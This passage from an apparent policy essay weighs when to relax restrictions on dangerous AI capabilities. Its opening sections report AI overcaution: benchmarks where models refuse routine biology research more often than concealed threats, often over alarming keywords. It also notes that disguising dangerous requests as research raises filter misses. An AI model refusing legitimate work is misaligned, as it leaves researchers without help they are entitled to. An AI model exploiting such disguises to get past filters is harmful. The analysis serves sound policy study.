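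*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 56 percent when the testers counted refusals as wrong answers. That moved it from second place to 94th.

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the filter and cut blocked biology requests by about 85 percent in its own testing. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork should notice the biggest difference. Fable 5 still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic does not recommend it or Fable 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development. For a virologist, the reduction may therefore be much smaller.

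Other models also refuse a lot of ordinary research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it carry out tasks, using 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed threat, all written by 14 specialists. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports refusal rates of 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and 1 to 62 percent on the threats. When testers simply asked the models to do the work, the models refused legitimate research more often than the threats. Refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the biology, so a model could refuse a harmless task because it contained an alarming keyword and accept one with a danger hidden in a protein file.

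A high refusal rate therefore hinders researchers and is a poor sign of safety. Better filters can block fewer harmless requests without giving attackers more help. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared two filters on 300 harmless requests about proteins. A general-purpose filter blocked 11.3 percent of them, and one built for biology blocked 1.0 percent. The biology filter also stopped 98.9 percent of dangerous requests, but only 92.0 percent when they were disguised as legitimate research, so the share it missed rose about sevenfold.

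*BioTIER* (2026) also found, across 52 models, that models could refuse more questions in the most dangerous areas without refusing more ordinary biology. But the models' scores for refusing dangerous questions differed by more than 90 percentage points, so a malicious user could look for a permissive model.

None of these studies puts a dollar value on *C*. A refusal might delay a researcher by a few minutes if another model can answer, or by months if none can. If 100,000 researchers each lost two hours a week, at $60 an hour for 48 weeks, the direct cost would be about $576 million a year. Delays to a treatment could cost far more, but they are hard to trace. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* gives one researcher's account of safeguards interfering with questions about vaccine design, but a single account is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Companies could get a better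 estimate by giving the restricted and unrestricted models to matched groups of biologists and comparing how much work each group finishes.

Restrictions can also slow work on the defenses that would justify lifting them. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) describes a view common among researchers that biological AI tools help defense more than attack, because scientists can use them to develop antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. If so, blocking defenders raises *C* and keeps *q* higher than it would otherwise be. Giving verified researchers access avoids much of this problem.

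### The case for lasting restriction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states. The paper recommends letting a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limiting its spread if it favors attackers and could cause catastrophic harm.

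Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still working on a cure. Power and water companies may leave flaws unpatched for years because they can't shut their systems down, or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, since an attacker needs only one that they overlooked. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the expensive American attempt to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which never made defense dominant.

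In the decision rule, this means *q* stays high for these threats however long a regulator waits, and *L* is enormous, so no plausible *C* would justify relaxing the restrictions. To make restrictions last, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, protect model weights from theft, and encourage AI companies to block malicious use.

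### The case for using limited time

Toner wrote partly in reply to that paper and agrees that misuse could be catastrophic, but doubts that restrictions can last. Chip tracking may limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but it won't stop someone from running a model with an older capability on eight chips in a basement. Toner therefore supports short delays to give defenders time, and suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation would settle for a delay of a year or two if asked what they had in mind.

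*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models how such restrictions weaken. In the model, each group compares what a capability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more groups want the capability, and the authorities have to watch more of them. Suppose ten dangerous groups can afford a capability at $100 million, and the number doubles whenever the cost halves. After four halvings, the cost is about $6 million and 160 groups can afford it. An agency that can watch only 100 groups has lost control by then, even though its policy hasn't changed.

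Export controls and similar measures delay this by raising the cost. Enforcement can delay it further if it doesn't get much more expensive as the number of groups grows. Sytsma recommends using the extra time to control whatever is needed to turn a capability into harm, such as the materials for a weapon, because those may stay scarce after the AI models have spread. Sytsma's model is simplified, so it explains how a restriction could fail but doesn't predict when.

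### The case for resilience over restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that most nonproliferation is harmful. If a few companies control the best models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a flaw in one model could affect them all. They compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. One leak of a model's weights can also undo the restriction, and restricting models draws attention away from defenses at the places where attacks would happen.

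In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions tend to expand. To contain a capability, governments would have to control open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They recall that the United States once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Automated tools for finding software flaws were also freely available for years, and defenders came to use them routinely.

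Their argument most relevant to a fixed classification is that people who rely on a restriction have less reason to pay for defenses, and that the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". A classification that can never be lowered would weaken the incentive further, because AI companies could not earn looser restrictions by helping to fund DNA screening or software patching. If the conditions for a downgrade were set in advance, companies would have a reason to help, but also a reason to exaggerate progress.

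The incentive argument is plausible, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't measure how much restriction reduces spending on defenses. Project Glasswing is a counterexample, since Anthropic restricted a model and used the delay to help defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan also say investment is lacking because resilience requires many agencies and legislatures to work together, which the US government does badly, while restricting a few companies takes only executive action. If that is the main obstacle, lifting restrictions would not by itself produce better defenses.

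### The reply that progress may be too fast

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, responded to *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. It expected AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and then advance far beyond anything society had prepared for. Defenses that work against today's criminals might be useless against such systems, just as an ordinary secure website offers little protection from a determined intelligence agency. The group worries mainly about AI escaping human control rather than about misuse.

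It also disputes the idea that wide access makes society more adaptable. A government that needed to tighten financial sanctions quickly after an attack could do so more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. For the same reason, a regulator could restore restrictions more easily if a handful of companies ran the most capable models. This is a strong argument for relaxing hosted access before allowing anyone to publish weights.

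### Where the positions differ on facts

Much of this dispute is about facts that a regulator could check.

| Question | Favors longer restriction | Favors earlier relaxation | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long can restrictions hold? | Years, with strict control of chips and weights | Months | Time until a comparable open-weight model appears |
| Who gains more from the capability? | Attackers | Defenders | Attack tests and patching records for the weakest sectors |
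| Can defenses keep pace with AI? | No, because progress speeds up | Yes, if governments invest | How long a passed test stays valid as models improve |
| Does restriction reduce spending on defenses? | No, it gives defenders time | Yes, it removes the pressure to act | Spending before and after restrictions change |

The recent lag of three to seven months supports Toner, Sytsma, and Kapoor and Narayanan on how long restrictions hold. But that lag occurred under existing controls. No government has tried everything that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, so the lag might be longer under a stricter system, which would also place a greater burden on everyone else.

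The two sides disagree less about hacking than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as Chrome, can be resilient, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. The patching data fit both views, since Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in one version of Firefox while many organizations took weeks to install urgent fixes. A regulator could therefore relax restrictions on AI help with securing well-maintained software much earlier than restrictions on help with attacking industrial control systems.

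The pace of AI progress is the hardest question to settle in advance. If capabilities improve quickly, *q* can rise while the defenses stay the same, because the regulator tested them against a weaker model. The regulator can allow for this without choosing between forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's, by letting each pass expire after a fixed time or when a much stronger model appears. If passes expire faster than defenders can renew them, the restrictions will stay in place.

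### If nobody can estimate *q* or *L*

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this whole way of deciding. Insurers can estimate car accident risk from millions of past accidents, but AI catastrophes have no such record and no precise model. Experts' estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. The benefits and drawbacks of a policy are just as uncertain, and some drawbacks, such as the loss of freedom, may be impossible to quantify meaningfully. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, is similarly concerned with how far biosecurity tests of AI models are from estimating real-world risk.

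The objection is a good reason to distrust any single figure. But a regulator still has to keep the restrictions or lift them, and either choice implies a judgment about whether *q* × *L* is larger than *C*. The AI Futures Project points to early 2020, when some people dismissed the danger of COVID-19 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. In effect, they treated uncertainty as evidence of safety, and a regulator who never relaxed a restriction because the risk was uncertain would make the opposite mistake.

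The decision is also less sensitive to *L* than it first appears. With the same test as before, a starting *q* of 50 percent and a *C* of $2 billion, the requirements are:

| Possible loss (*L*) | Break-even *q* | Independent passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 10% | 2 |
| $200 billion | 1% | 3 |
| $2 trillion | 0.1% | 5 |
| $20 trillion | 0.01% | 6 |

*L* grows a thousandfold in this table, but the number of required passes only triples, because each independent pass cuts the odds that the defenses are inadequate by almost a factor of five. A regulator who can't tell whether the loss would be $200 billion or $2 trillion could ask for five passes, which would be enough for either.

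Shared weaknesses are a bigger problem. If one in ten inadequate defenses can pass every test, *q* stays above 9 percent, and relaxing is worthwhile only if *L* is below about $22 billion. *q* can fall to 1 percent only if no more than about one in 100 inadequate defenses has such a weakness. Nobody has measured this rate for any defense against AI misuse, and doing so would be very hard. For capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, a regulator may never have enough evidence for a full downgrade, although it could still allow limited access for verified defenders.

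Someone also has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, criticize AI companies and safety organizations for making that decision themselves. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people per year, comparable to the risks of everyday life, but thought that in a democracy experts should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. Reactor engineers had better models of failure than anyone has for AI misuse, so estimates of misuse risk would be less reliable. A legislature could still set the acceptable loss, and the regulator could decide whether tests of the defenses gave strong enough evidence that losses would stay within it.
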